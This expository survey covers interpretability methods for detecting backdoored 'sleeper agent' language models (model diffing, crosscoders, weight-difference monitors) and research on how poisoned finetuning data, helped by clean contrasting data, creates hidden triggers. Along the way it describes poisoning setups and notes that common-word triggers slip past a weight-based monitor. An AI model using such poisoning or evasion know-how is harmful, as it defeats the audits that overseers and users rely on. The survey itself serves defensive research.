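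Both paths matter because features can rotate for different reasons. A feature for the word "HATE" may rotate as soon as the autoencoder trains on text full of "I HATE YOU", whichever model produced the activations. On the data-first path, this happens by stage D, so the feature changes little in the step to F. A feature for chat formatting that finetuning has altered on all text rotates when the model changes, which happens by stage M on the model-first path. A feature meaning "the deployment tag is here, so the hidden goal applies" requires both a model that has learned this rule and text that contains the tag. The autoencoder has both only at F, so this feature should rotate in the last step of either path. When Bricken and colleagues plotted the steps of a single path, the features of interest were mixed in with unrelated ones.

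They first tried this on an "I hate you" model that reasons in a scratchpad. In the last step of both paths, 169 features had a cosine similarity below 0.7. The researchers gave Claude the text fragments that activated each feature most strongly and asked it to flag features related to the backdoor. Claude flagged 12 percent of the 169, compared with 4 percent of 500 random features. The most striking feature was active only where the model wrote in its scratchpad that the tag was missing. Another was active where the model wrote that the tag was present and that it should pursue its "true goal".

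Steering with this second feature made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly in reply to an ordinary request without the tag. When the tag was present, clamping the feature (holding its strength at zero) didn't stop the backdoor, but clamping between 10 and 200 features with similar directions did. With 10 clamped, the model still mentioned the tag in its scratchpad but wrote that its goal was to be helpful, and it then helped with the user's code.

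So the feature is sufficient for the behaviour but not necessary, possibly because the autoencoder split a single signal among several similar features. Removing 200 directions is also an imprecise intervention, and the researchers report no control in which they clamped the same number of unrelated features.

### The control without a sleeper agent

Bricken and colleagues then repeated the procedure with the same text but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had no backdoor. They also applied it to sleeper agents that write vulnerable code without a scratchpad. Most of the experiments used models somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, and one used a model of that size.

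| Comparison | Flagged among features that rotated on both paths | Flagged among random features |
|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" sleeper agent | 12% | 4% |
| Same text, no sleeper agent | 17% | 3% |
| Coding sleeper agent | 17% | 4% |
| Coding sleeper agent, full-size Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |

The control had a higher share of flagged features than the first sleeper agent. The method is sensitive, since it picks up features related to the sleeper agent data from a mix that is 99 percent other text. But it has low specificity, because it picks them up even when the model has never learned the backdoor. An auditor who saw only the control's 17 percent would have raised a false alarm. Any change of model, combined with text about hating the user, can rotate features that respond to that text.

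Other evidence did distinguish the control from the backdoored model. Most of the control's flagged features responded to single words, such as "HATE", and had rotated less than those in the backdoored model. The researchers tried steering with them at many strengths and in many combinations, but this never produced the backdoor behaviour. That was expected, since the control had not been trained to connect the tag with the phrase.

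The coding models passed the steering test too. Two features stood out. One responded to code that extracts files into places it shouldn't. The other responded to the full stop after "Current year: 2024", and steering with it produced code that asked users for their passwords. In the full-size model, the most prominent feature responded to a stock sentence asking for code. Claude did not flag it, because the fragments were too short to include the year that came before the sentence, so the percentages for the coding models may be too low.

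A later replication used the 33-million-parameter TinyStories Instruct model and a feature dictionary that covered five points in the residual stream instead of one. It found that 71 percent of the active features that rotated on both paths were relevant to the backdoor. This figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 12 percent, because the replicators counted a feature as relevant if its five most activating tokens all came from the trigger or from "I HATE YOU". The single-word features in Anthropic's control would probably also have passed that test.

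The replication also showed that the method is ambiguous. The two paths end with the same model and text but produce different dictionaries, and a feature can be relevant to the backdoor in one dictionary but not in the other.

Stage-wise diffing requires the finetuning data, which is a more serious limitation for auditing. Someone with that data could read the poisoned examples directly, although they may be hard to spot among millions of others. The method is more useful for studying a known backdoor than for finding an unknown one.

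### Crosscoders

A crosscoder compares two models in a single training run. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it as a variant of the sparse autoencoder. Both models process the same text. Write h for the original model's activation at some token and h′ for the finetuned model's. The encoder computes one strength for each feature from both:

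fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · h + eᵢ′ · h′ + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ and eᵢ′ are learned vectors and cᵢ is a constant. Two decoders then use the same strengths to rebuild the two activations, each with its own directions:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

h′ ≈ b′ + f₁d₁′ + f₂d₂′ + …

Training minimizes the two squared reconstruction errors plus a penalty that keeps most strengths at zero:

loss = (error for h)² + (error for h′)² + λ Σ fᵢ(|dᵢ| + |dᵢ′|)

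The number λ sets how much the penalty counts. If a feature helps to rebuild only the finetuned model's activations, a nonzero dᵢ adds to the penalty and brings no benefit, so training shrinks dᵢ towards zero. Researchers can then sort the features by relative norm:

r = |dᵢ′| / (|dᵢ| + |dᵢ′|)

A value near 0.5 indicates that both models share the feature, a value near 1 indicates that only the finetuned model has it, and a value near 0 indicates that only the original has it.

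The sorting depends on the penalty adding the lengths of dᵢ and dᵢ′. Suppose dᵢ′ has length 1. Giving dᵢ a length of 0.1 raises the sum by 10 percent. If the penalty were instead the square root of the summed squares, it would rise by only about 0.5 percent, and small vectors would remain nonzero after training. Adding the lengths pushes small vectors to zero, which separates the groups cleanly.

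Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups. Between four and five thousand were specific to each model, and nearly all the rest were shared. For most shared features, the feature's directions in the two models were closely aligned. For a few thousand, they were barely aligned or even opposed, and the researchers suspect that the finetuned model uses those concepts in a new way. Most of the model-specific features were hard to interpret.

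*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that the model-specific features were active about ten times as often as the shared ones, and that many responded to several unrelated things. The paper attributes this to the fact that a model-specific feature reduces the error for only one model, while a shared feature reduces it for both. When a crosscoder has fewer features than the models have concepts, it therefore learns a model-specific feature only if that feature covers several concepts.

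In a test of this on artificial data with known concepts, specific features were more active than shared ones when there were 1,024 features for 700 concepts, but not when there were 4,096 for 450. The first case was crowded even though it had more features than concepts, presumably because many features went to combinations of concepts. Real models are almost certainly crowded too, because even the largest dictionaries cover only part of what a model represents.

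To fix this, the researchers reserved about 10,000 of the 250,000 features for both models to share and reduced the penalty on them to 10–20 percent of its normal level. These features absorb much of what the models have in common. The researchers then compared an "I hate you" sleeper agent with a model trained only to be helpful. Most of the model-specific features now had a single meaning, and about 90 percent related to the repeated phrase or the deployment tag. In the earlier stage-wise work, a standard crosscoder had found such features but had not separated them from many unrelated ones.

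This result is striking, but it comes from a short research note on a backdoor with a crude trigger and response. It also provides little evidence of what an auditor would find without any triggered text.

### Features that only look new

A feature that a crosscoder assigns only to the finetuned model may also exist in the original. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways the sparsity penalty can cause this mistake.

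Complete shrinkage can occur when the original model has a concept but represents it more weakly than the finetuned model does. The penalty on dᵢ can then outweigh the small gain in accuracy from keeping it nonzero, in which case training sets dᵢ to zero. The original model's activations still contain the concept, but the crosscoder leaves it in the reconstruction error.

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder rebuilds the concept in the original model, but with different features from those it uses for the finetuned model. Suppose both models represent refusal equally, with directions of length 1 and a strength of 2. One shared feature adds a penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. A pair of features, one for each model, also adds 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4. Both solutions rebuild the activations equally well, so they have the same loss, and training doesn't favor the shared feature, which is the correct solution.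 Minder and colleagues found real pairs of this kind with a cosine similarity of 1.

Splitting adds one feature to each model's count, which may partly explain why Mishra-Sharma and colleagues kept finding almost equal numbers of features specific to each model. They had no confirmed explanation for this symmetry, and it doesn't appear in every pair of models.

To test whether a feature is really new, Minder and colleagues find the multiple β of its contribution that best fits part of the original model's activations. They do the same for the finetuned model, then divide the original model's β by the finetuned model's. If β is fitted to the reconstruction errors and the ratio is well above zero, shrinkage made the feature look new. If β is fitted to the reconstructions and the ratio is as high as it is for shared features, the cause is decoupling.

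They applied this to the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B. The standard crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as specific to the chat model, but most of them failed the test. The penalty therefore partly caused the clean separation into groups that Lindsey and colleagues had observed.

BatchTopK is an alternative that removes the penalty on lengths. For a batch of n tokens, it keeps the 100n strongest feature activations, after scaling by the decoder lengths, and sets the rest to zero. A small dᵢ then incurs almost no penalty, which removes the cause of shrinkage. The limit also discourages decoupling, because a redundant pair of features takes up two of the 100n places where one shared feature would take up one. Most of the features that this crosscoder assigned to the chat model passed the test. Their subjects included false statements by the user, questions about the model's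 feelings, and several grounds for refusing a request.

The researchers also checked whether the features affected behaviour. They added groups of features to the base model's activations, fed the result into the chat model's later layers, and measured how much the predictions differed from the chat model's. Near the start of a response, the half of the selected BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms closed 50 percent of the gap, and the other half closed 6 percent. In the standard crosscoder, features with lower relative norms closed slightly more of the gap than those with higher ones.

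The corrected method still does not settle the earlier question of whether finetuning reuses existing computation or adds new computation. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept that finetuning created from an old one that finetuning made active in new contexts. A feature with a relative norm of 1 could be either. The crosscoder's errors still contained a lot of information about the chat model's behaviour.

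### Narrow finetuning and Delta-Crosscoder

Chat training changes almost every response, whereas a backdoor may change only a few activations on a tiny share of inputs. Those activations contribute so little to the average error that a crosscoder can do well on its training objective without representing them.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, tackle this by training the crosscoder to predict the difference between the two models as well as the activations themselves. They add a term to the loss:

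delta loss = |(h′ − h) − Σ fᵢ(dᵢ′ − dᵢ)|²

The sum covers only the 80 percent of features that the researchers didn't reserve as shared, so the shared features cannot account for the difference. They also amplified the signal by using text that the models wrote. They sampled 200,000 prompts, had the original model answer half and the finetuned model the other half, and then ran the prompts and answers through both models. If finetuning changed the answers, these texts include the changes.

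The researchers tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten model organisms with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Six had emergent misalignment, two had learned false facts from synthetic documents, one gave hints about a secret word without revealing it, and one had learned a preference for cats from sequences of numbers. The researchers steered each model with the three features that had the highest relative norms. Delta-Crosscoder found at least one feature tied to the finetuned behaviour in all ten models. A version of the reserved-feature crosscoder succeeded in six, and BatchTopK crosscoders in four or five (the paper gives both figures for one of these crosscoders).

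One organism was finetuned to claim that professional bakers recommend an oven temperature of 450°F for cakes. Steering the original model with the recovered feature made it endorse the same claim, which it rejected without steering. The original model's later layers could therefore use the feature without finetuning, as the reuse hypothesis predicts. The result for the cat preference was less clear, because steering made the original model express fondness for animals in general, including dogs and elephants.

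As a control, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of a Llama model. All the relative norms fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so the extra loss doesn't produce differences where none exist. But this is a much easier test than Anthropic's control. An auditor needs to tell a backdoored finetune from a harmless one, and this comparison didn't include a harmless finetune.

The paper also claims a false positive rate of zero, but it uses "false positive" for a miss, meaning an organism in which a method finds no useful feature. By the usual definition, there were false positives, because in most cases only the highest-ranked of the three features had any systematic effect.

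None of the ten organisms has a trigger. Their false beliefs and bad advice appear in the finetuned models' answers to ordinary questions. The method gets its sensitivity from these answers, but a well-hidden backdoor would leave them almost unchanged, so they would contain little signal. By default, the researchers also included the finetuning data when they had it, although they report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference. No one has tested whether Delta-Crosscoder would find a backdoor without triggered text.

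Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserve some features for each model by setting their directions in the other model to zero. On artificial data, this recovered more of the concepts that were specific to one model, but it usually also mislabelled more shared concepts as specific to one model. They argue that an auditor should accept these extra errors, since missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one.

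Developers have snapshots from throughout training, so they can compare more than the two endpoints. Jiralerspong and Bricken note that Anthropic did this for its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the safety report published with the model), using model diffing to track how behaviours that depend on the model's awareness of being evaluated emerged during training. An outside auditor usually has only the released model and perhaps its base, so cannot make this comparison.

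### A rank-one weight change

Every method so far depends on running text through the models. The weights can be compared directly. The simplest case is a LoRA update of rank one, in which the added matrix is the product of one column b and one row aᵀ:

W′ = W + baᵀ

For an input activation h, the output becomes

W′h = Wh + b(a · h)

The vector a determines which inputs the update responds to, and b determines what it adds. Suppose that a · h is about 0.1 on ordinary prompts and 4 when the trigger is present, and that b has length 2. The update then shifts the output by 0.2 on ordinary prompts and by 8 on triggered ones. Someone who compares activations on ordinary text has only the shift of 0.2 to work with, a fortieth of the full effect. (A method called the Activation Difference Lens looks for faint shifts of this kind.)

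Someone who has both sets of weights can subtract W from W′ to get baᵀ. Every column of this matrix is a multiple of b, so they can read the direction of b from any nonzero column without ever seeing the trigger. The matrix doesn't determine the length of b, because doubling b and halving a gives the same matrix.

Every row is a multiple of a, so an auditor can also recover the direction of a. But this doesn't reveal the trigger, because a is a vector of activations at one layer, and the auditor would still have to find text that earlier layers turn into an activation pointing along a. Knowing b doesn't fully reveal the behaviour either. In an early layer, b may be just a signal that later layers turn into vulnerable code or an insult.

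Real updates have higher rank and affect many matrices. A standard tool, the singular value decomposition, breaks any weight difference into rank-one pieces:

W′ − W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u and v has length 1, and the sizes σ are in decreasing order. The u's are at right angles to one another, and so are the v's. In the rank-one example, u₁ is b and v₁ is a, each scaled to length 1 (up to sign), and σ₁ is the product of the lengths of a and b. When one matrix contains several changes, the pieces may not match them one to one, since the directions of two learned behaviours need not be at right angles. The backdoor may also be much smaller than the largest piece.

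### Monitoring the singular vectors

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use these directions to flag suspicious inputs. In every layer, they compute the top 20 u's for the attention output matrix and for the MLP output matrix. While the model runs, they measure the cosine similarity between each token's activation and each direction, and record the lowest and highest values so far. They flag any input whose similarity to any direction falls outside the recorded range, then widen the range to include it.

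The system raises many false alarms at first and fewer as it sees more inputs. If n inputs come from the same source in random order, the chance that the last one sets a new high or low on a given direction is at most 2/n. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this bound falls to 1 percent after 256,000 ordinary inputs.

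Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of finetuning method and trigger type, all on models that comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present. In eight combinations, the monitor flagged at least 93 percent of triggered prompts and fewer than 1 percent of ordinary prompts. In the ninth, a LoRA model with several triggers, it flagged 27 percent of triggered prompts, and 67 percent once the model had written its response. The paper's summary of "93% to 100%" leaves this case out.

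The poor result probably occurred because that model's triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appeared in the ordinary traffic used to set the ranges. Values that should have stood out therefore fell inside the normal range. Detection was much better when the researchers repeated the test with other trigger words. An attacker who chose a common phrase or an everyday topic would cause the same problem, though the backdoor would also activate by accident more often.

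A case study compared the method with probes on a model backdoored through poisoned reinforcement learning. One direction from the weight difference cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without. Probes built from pairs of contrasting sentences did not, though they did separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The direction was only the twelfth largest for its matrix, so checking only the top few would have missed it.

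The monitor catches a backdoor when somebody uses it. To audit models before release, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million transcripts through each of three public chat models, collected those with the most extreme values on each direction, and had another model summarize what they had in common. The subjects included refusals, mathematics, emojis and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Some of these matched the models' actual behavior. Qwen had the most directions related to emojis, and it used emojis in 50 percent of its answers to suitable prompts, compared with 26 percent for OLMo and 6 percent for Llama.

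As the researchers acknowledge, this kind of audit cannot find a backdoor if no transcript contains the trigger. They could compute the directions without text, but they interpreted the directions by looking at text.

### Turning weight differences into words

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) translates the difference between a model's weights before and after finetuning into words, without running any prompts that contain the trigger. At each layer, the method takes the largest output directions of the weight difference and ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly each direction promotes it. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should rank near the top.

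The simplest ranking applies the model's output layer directly to the direction, ignoring the layers in between. The researchers got better results with a matrix that approximates the average effect of those layers. They built several backdoors in a model with 4 billion parameters, including ones that produced a fixed reply, a recurring topic or compliance with harmful requests. They made two versions of each and trained one of them to behave like the original model on clean prompts. In 11 of 12 settings, the improved method ranked a word naming the backdoor behaviour in its top ten. On the versions without the extra training, comparing the output probabilities of the original and backdoored models worked as well as any other method. No method they tried was robust to every change in how the backdoor was trained.

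These figures measure how well the methods rank a word that the researchers chose in advance. A real auditor doesn't know the word and must decide which of many lists of tokens looks suspicious.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also looked at the input side of the weight difference, which corresponds to a in the rank-one example. They ranked tokens by how strongly each one matched what the finetuned matrices had learned to respond to. When the hidden behaviour did not dominate the training data, the trigger came first or second. It ranked just as high in a control model trained on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. The model had learned to respond to the string because it occurred in the finetuning data, whether or not it activated a hidden behaviour. As in Anthropic's stage-wise control, the comparison had picked up the data rather than the backdoor. An auditor can still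 use the ranking as a list of candidates and try each one to see whether the behaviour changes.

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained a model to describe the change in its own weights. They made 4,760 rank-one LoRA updates for the same model. Each update made the model bring up a particular topic, such as American basketball, when the prompt began with a particular three-digit code. They then trained a second LoRA adapter on 4,660 of these updates. With this adapter and one of the updates attached, the model learned to answer "What topic were you trained on?" with the hidden topic.

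For 100 held-out updates, a model judge scored the answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic. For Qwen3-4B, the adapter averaged 4.76. The finetuned model scored 1.21 when asked the same question without the adapter, and guessing the topic from its answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter was not trained on invisible-character triggers, but it still averaged 4.66 or 4.58 on them, depending on where the character appeared. It also worked on higher-rank updates and, less reliably, on full finetuning.

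The adapter trained to identify hidden topics did not transfer to other kinds of change. Goel and colleagues trained a separate adapter to summarize news stories that finetuning had taught a model, and it scored 4.22 on that task. On hidden topics it scored 1.22, about the same as using no adapter. The topic adapter did as badly on news. An auditor would therefore need thousands of examples of roughly the right kind of change in the right model, and would already need a good idea of what to look for to get them.

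The researchers also trained adapters to report the three-digit code instead of the topic. For each of five models, the adapters got none right out of 100, where random guessing would average about one in a thousand. Goel and colleagues suggest that the code is harder to name. An adapter can name the topic just by triggering some version of the behaviour that the update already produces, but to name the code it has to work backwards through whatever detects the code, and a function that is easy to run can be very hard to invert. The researchers call this explanation partly speculative.

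The high trigger rankings that Petrowitsch and colleagues obtained don't necessarily conflict with this failure. Their method scores tokens one at a time, which suits a trigger that contains a distinctive token. A three-digit code is distinctive only as a combination, because individual digits are common in all kinds of text. Whether a trigger can be read from the weights may therefore depend on whether the model learned to detect a single token, a particular sequence or a meaning.

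## How training data turn a feature of the prompt into a trigger

The feature a model learns to detect depends on its training examples. Besides its trigger, every poisoned example contains a task, such as writing code or continuing a list of numbers. If every poisoned response shows some unusual behaviour, training could tie that behaviour to the trigger, to the task, or to neither, in which case the model would show it everywhere. Any of these would fit the poisoned examples. Determining which part of the input is responsible for the output is a credit-assignment problem.

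Clean examples can teach a model to associate a behaviour with the trigger rather than the task. If they show the same task without the trigger or the behaviour, the task no longer explains the behaviour, but the trigger does. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Homeopathic Learning* with poisoned examples that taught a model little or nothing on their own. Adding clean data often created a backdoor, even though one would expect it to dilute the weak poison further. They named the effect after homeopathy, a pseudoscience whose practitioners believe that dilution makes a remedy stronger.

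### Number lists from a German-speaking teacher

Their main experiment uses subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. Researchers tell a teacher model to have some trait, such as an obsession with cats, and have it write something unrelated, such as continuations of number sequences. They then finetune a student model on the numbers. The student sometimes acquires the trait even though the data contain no mention of it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a student that starts an answer with "Purrfect!" The teacher and student must start from the same weights, plausibly because the trait slightly shifts which numbers the teacher writes, and a copy of the same model can best reproduce that shift by moving its activations towards the trait.

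To make the poisoned examples, Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, then had it continue number lists in prompts that contained the name Michael. The same model wrote the clean examples without the German instruction, from prompts with other names or no name. A filter removed lists containing numbers with strong cultural associations, such as 13 and 666, and kept only lists of whole numbers, so the student model's training data contained no German words. The researchers then gave the student ten ordinary prompts, such as a request for a short story, five times each with and without the name.

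A student finetuned on only 5,000 poisoned lists never answered in German. A student finetuned on those lists plus 100,000 clean ones answered in German 72.0 percent of the time when the prompt contained "Michael", and never when it contained another name or no name.

The larger dataset also meant more training steps, so the researchers trained a student on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as they used for the largest mixture. This student gave no German answers. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones produced German answers at most 4.0 percent of the time, about as often with unfamiliar names as with Michael. So neither longer training nor more poisoned lists explains the jump to 72.0 percent.

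They also fixed the dataset at 30,000 lists and varied the share that was poisoned. The German rate was 0 percent when all the lists were clean, rose to 58.7 percent when 30 percent were poisoned, and fell back to 0 percent when all were poisoned. In a second set of runs, the German rate was 36.7 percent with 30 percent of the lists poisoned and peaked with 35 percent poisoned. The rise and fall is therefore better established than the height or position of the peak.

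The student needed a feature that separated the poisoned examples from the clean ones. Removing the names from every prompt brought the rate to 0 percent in all nine settings tested, including some where it had exceeded 90 percent. The clean examples also had to resemble the poisoned ones. Replacing all the clean lists with general instructions and answers brought the rate to 0 percent. Replacing half of them lowered it from 33.6 percent to 28.4 or 10.4 percent, depending on who wrote the answers.

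### When poison was enough

Google's Gemma 3 4B showed the same effect with 15,000 poisoned lists, as its German rate rose from 0 to 98.7 percent when the researchers added clean data. With enough poisoned lists, it also learned the behaviour without clean data. The highest German rate during training then averaged 26 percent with 50,000 poisoned lists, 76 percent with 100,000 and 100 percent with 200,000. Even then, the model never answered in German without the trigger, the name Michael, although the finetuning data contained no examples of the task without it.

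It also mattered when the name was added to the prompts. In one variant, the teacher wrote its lists for prompts without a name, and the researchers added "Michael" to the prompts afterwards. After training on 30,000 poisoned lists and no clean data, Qwen3-8B answered in German 28 to 70 percent of the time when the prompt contained "Michael". Contrast with clean data can create a trigger, but it isn't always necessary.

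### Bird names, reward hacking and digits

Three other experiments do not rely on subliminal learning. In the first, the poisoned prompts ask for a bird's name on behalf of Michael, and the responses are obsolete names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838), such as "Arctic Yager". The clean prompts ask on behalf of James or Alice, and the responses are current names from the same book. The trait is a tendency to answer unrelated questions as someone from the 19th century would.

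The second experiment uses examples of reward hacking, which means gaming the stated measure of success. In one example, the score depends, according to the prompt, on the share of technical terms in a definition, and the response is little more than a list of such terms. The trigger is a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that makes passing the grading script the model's only goal. The clean examples are the untrained model's own answers to similar tasks under an ordinary system prompt. The trait is broad misalignment, which never appears in the training data.

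The third trains a small network to recognize handwritten digits. The poisoned images are digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the wrong label, 7. The clean images show the same digits without the patch and with correct labels. Every dataset also contains correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s without this patch. The test is whether adding the patch to such digits makes the network classify them as 7.

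| Experiment | Trigger | Poison without clean data | Poison with clean data | With clean data, trigger absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German numbers, Qwen3-8B | "Michael" | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| Bird names, Qwen3-8B | "Michael" | 8.1% | 71.9% | At most 6.1% |
| Reward hacking, Qwen3-8B | System prompt | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| Digits, small classifier | White patch | 9.8% | 60.5% | At most 0.3% |

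The bird figures are probably too high, because the model that judged the answers was lenient. When a person checked 220 of the Gemma answers that the judge had counted, only 55.5 percent showed a coherent 19th-century persona, and many of the others contained just a few archaic fragments. Even the fragments appeared only when the prompt included "Michael". In a control with the same number of training steps but 100 poisoned examples instead of 600, Gemma's rate was 7.7 percent instead of 77.3 percent.

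The reward-hacking effect is the smallest. The untrained model already gave misaligned answers 4.3 percent of the time under the trigger prompt, and the researchers reported each run at its worst point in training, which raises the figures slightly. However, the dataset always had 970 examples, so the rise came from replacing poisoned examples with clean ones. The type of clean data also mattered. The rate was 9.7 percent with general instructions and 6.0 percent with mathematics problems, which is no higher than with poisoned data alone.

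The digit experiment shows most directly which feature the network links to the label. When the network trained on patched 0s to 4s labeled 7, with no clean 0s to 4s, it linked the label to the digits' shapes and called 83.5 percent of 0s to 4s a 7 even without the patch. Adding 9,000 clean 0s to 4s removed that association, and the patch then also worked on 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, which had never had the patch in training. Adding 9,000 clean 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead did not help. Every run had the same number of steps, so with the clean digits added, the network saw each poisoned image about 8 times instead of 38.

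### A regression model

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of features while penalizing large weights. Let u be the strength of the task feature in an example, v the strength of the trigger feature, and y how much of the trait the response shows. The model chooses the two weights that minimize

Σ (y − w₁u − w₂v)² + λ(w₁² + w₂²)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, which represents finetuning's tendency to stay close to the original model. Every example contains the task feature, but only poisoned examples also contain the trigger feature. The researchers assume that the task feature is much larger, since it covers the whole form of the request and response while the trigger is only a name. A large feature needs only a small weight to produce a given output, so the penalty favours using the task feature to produce it.

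As an example with made-up numbers, suppose the task feature is 3, the trigger feature is 1, and the target is 1. Any weights that satisfy 3w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit the poisoned examples exactly. Using only the trigger requires weights of (0, 1), whose squares sum to 1. Using only the task requires (⅓, 0), whose squares sum to about 0.11. The smallest sum is 0.10, at (0.3, 0.1), so weak regularization leads to these weights. The task then contributes 0.9 of the output and the trigger contributes 0.1. An ordinary chat prompt that mentions Michael contains the trigger but not the task, so the output is only 0.1.

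Adding many clean examples with features (3, 0) and a target of 0 pushes w₁ towards 0, and the poisoned examples then push w₂ towards 1. The weights approach (0, 1), so the trigger alone produces the full behaviour, even though the poisoned examples have not changed.

For nₚ poisoned and n꜀ clean examples, the general formula for the share of the trait that the model attributes to the trigger is

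L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + qn꜀))

The constant a is λ divided by the square of the task feature, and c is λ divided by the square of the trigger feature. The number q measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned task, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same prompts without the trigger. Clarke and colleagues plot the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500. With these values and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 clean examples at q = 1.

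The formula matches several of the results. Unrelated data have no effect, because q is 0. L cannot exceed 1/(1 + c/nₚ) however much clean data there is, so a minimum amount of poison is necessary. In the experiment with 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B learned the German backdoor from 500 poisoned lists but not from 400. For a dataset of fixed size, L peaks at an intermediate share of poison.

The position of that peak fits the formula less well. It should be at √q/(1 + √q), which is one half when the clean examples match perfectly. The German peaks at 30 and 35 percent imply a q of only 0.2 to 0.3, though the prompts differed in little besides the name. Gemma's peak in the bird experiment, at 8 to 15 percent, implies a q below 0.04. The formula describes the general shape of the curves, but these values of q are hard to reconcile with what q is supposed to measure.

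### What the linear model leaves out

The regression is given two features with fixed sizes, whereas a network computes its own features, and finetuning can change them. The network could also represent the combination "Michael is asking for numbers" as a feature. That feature would fit the poisoned and clean lists perfectly, but it wouldn't make the model speak German in an ordinary chat. The regression has no such feature, so its setup already assumes the surprising generalization from number lists to ordinary chats.

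Associations from pretraining may also matter. The researchers trained one student on five names at once, each paired with a different language. When the names suited the languages (such as Wilhelm for German and Pierre for French), the student learned all five pairs, though its "Swahili" answers were repetitive text. With five common American names, it learned only German and French. A regression that treats every name as an equally strong new feature would not predict this difference.

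Clarke and colleagues also looked for the credit assignment inside two students from the German experiment. They measured how far finetuning had shifted the activations on chat prompts along the direction that the instruction to speak German adds to the original model's residual stream. In a late layer, the instruction itself produced a shift of length 736. In a student trained only on 100,000 poisoned lists, the activations had shifted 100 units in the German direction when the prompt contained "Michael" and 51 when it contained other names, too little to change the language of the student's answers. In a student trained on the mixture, they had shifted 600 units with "Michael", while the shift with other names was almost at right angles to the German direction.

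This broadly supports the explanation, since poison alone produced a weak shift towards German on every kind of prompt. But under the regression's assumption that chat prompts contain none of the task feature, prompts with other names shouldn't have moved towards German at all. The measurement also covers only one student of each kind.

In the five-language students, the activations seem more informative than the weights. Each name moved the activations most strongly towards its own language in all three runs. But in the matrices that the researchers examined, the largest singular directions of the weight change were no closer to the language directions than random directions were. An auditor who relied on those singular directions would have missed all five behaviours.

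The regression does not account for other results. It predicts that poisoned examples alone will fail, however many there are, which is wrong for Gemma. It also predicts that adding both poisoned and clean examples will strengthen the backdoor. But in an experiment with a misaligned teacher, the student reached 70 percent with about 5,000 poisoned and 95,000 clean lists, and only 26 percent with 150,000 of each. The optimizer matters too. Gemma never learned the German backdoor with plain gradient descent, which applies the same step size to every weight, although the researchers acknowledge that these runs may have trained too little.

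The effect does not seem to depend on LoRA, since Gemma also learned the backdoor in all nine runs of full finetuning, although the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* suggests otherwise. Gemma later lost the backdoor in six of those runs and in none of nine comparable LoRA runs, but the two groups used different learning rates.

### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

An earlier result seems to conflict with this, because it suggests that the amount of clean data hardly matters. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so larger models got more text, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through it. Each poisoned document had ordinary text, then a trigger, then random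 tokens, so a backdoored model would write gibberish after the trigger.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. Souly and colleagues found that the absolute number of poisoned documents mattered far more than the percentage. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

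They found the same pattern in finetuning when they trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests if a trigger was present and to refuse otherwise. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

The regression formula is consistent with both sets of results. Once there is plenty of matching clean data, the last term in the denominator almost disappears and L depends only on the number of poisoned examples. Pretraining probably meets this condition from the start, since nearly all of the text lacks the trigger and continues normally. The finetuning experiments had matching clean data by design, because for every poisoned example the researchers included a harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal. The data they varied were harmless instructions, which provide little evidence about whether the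 trigger or the harmful request explains compliance.

The poisoned and contrasting examples also increased together in that design, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. It did not include poisoned examples without contrasting ones, the condition in which Clarke and colleagues found almost no effect. Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining, so this way of reconciling the two papers is still a hypothesis.

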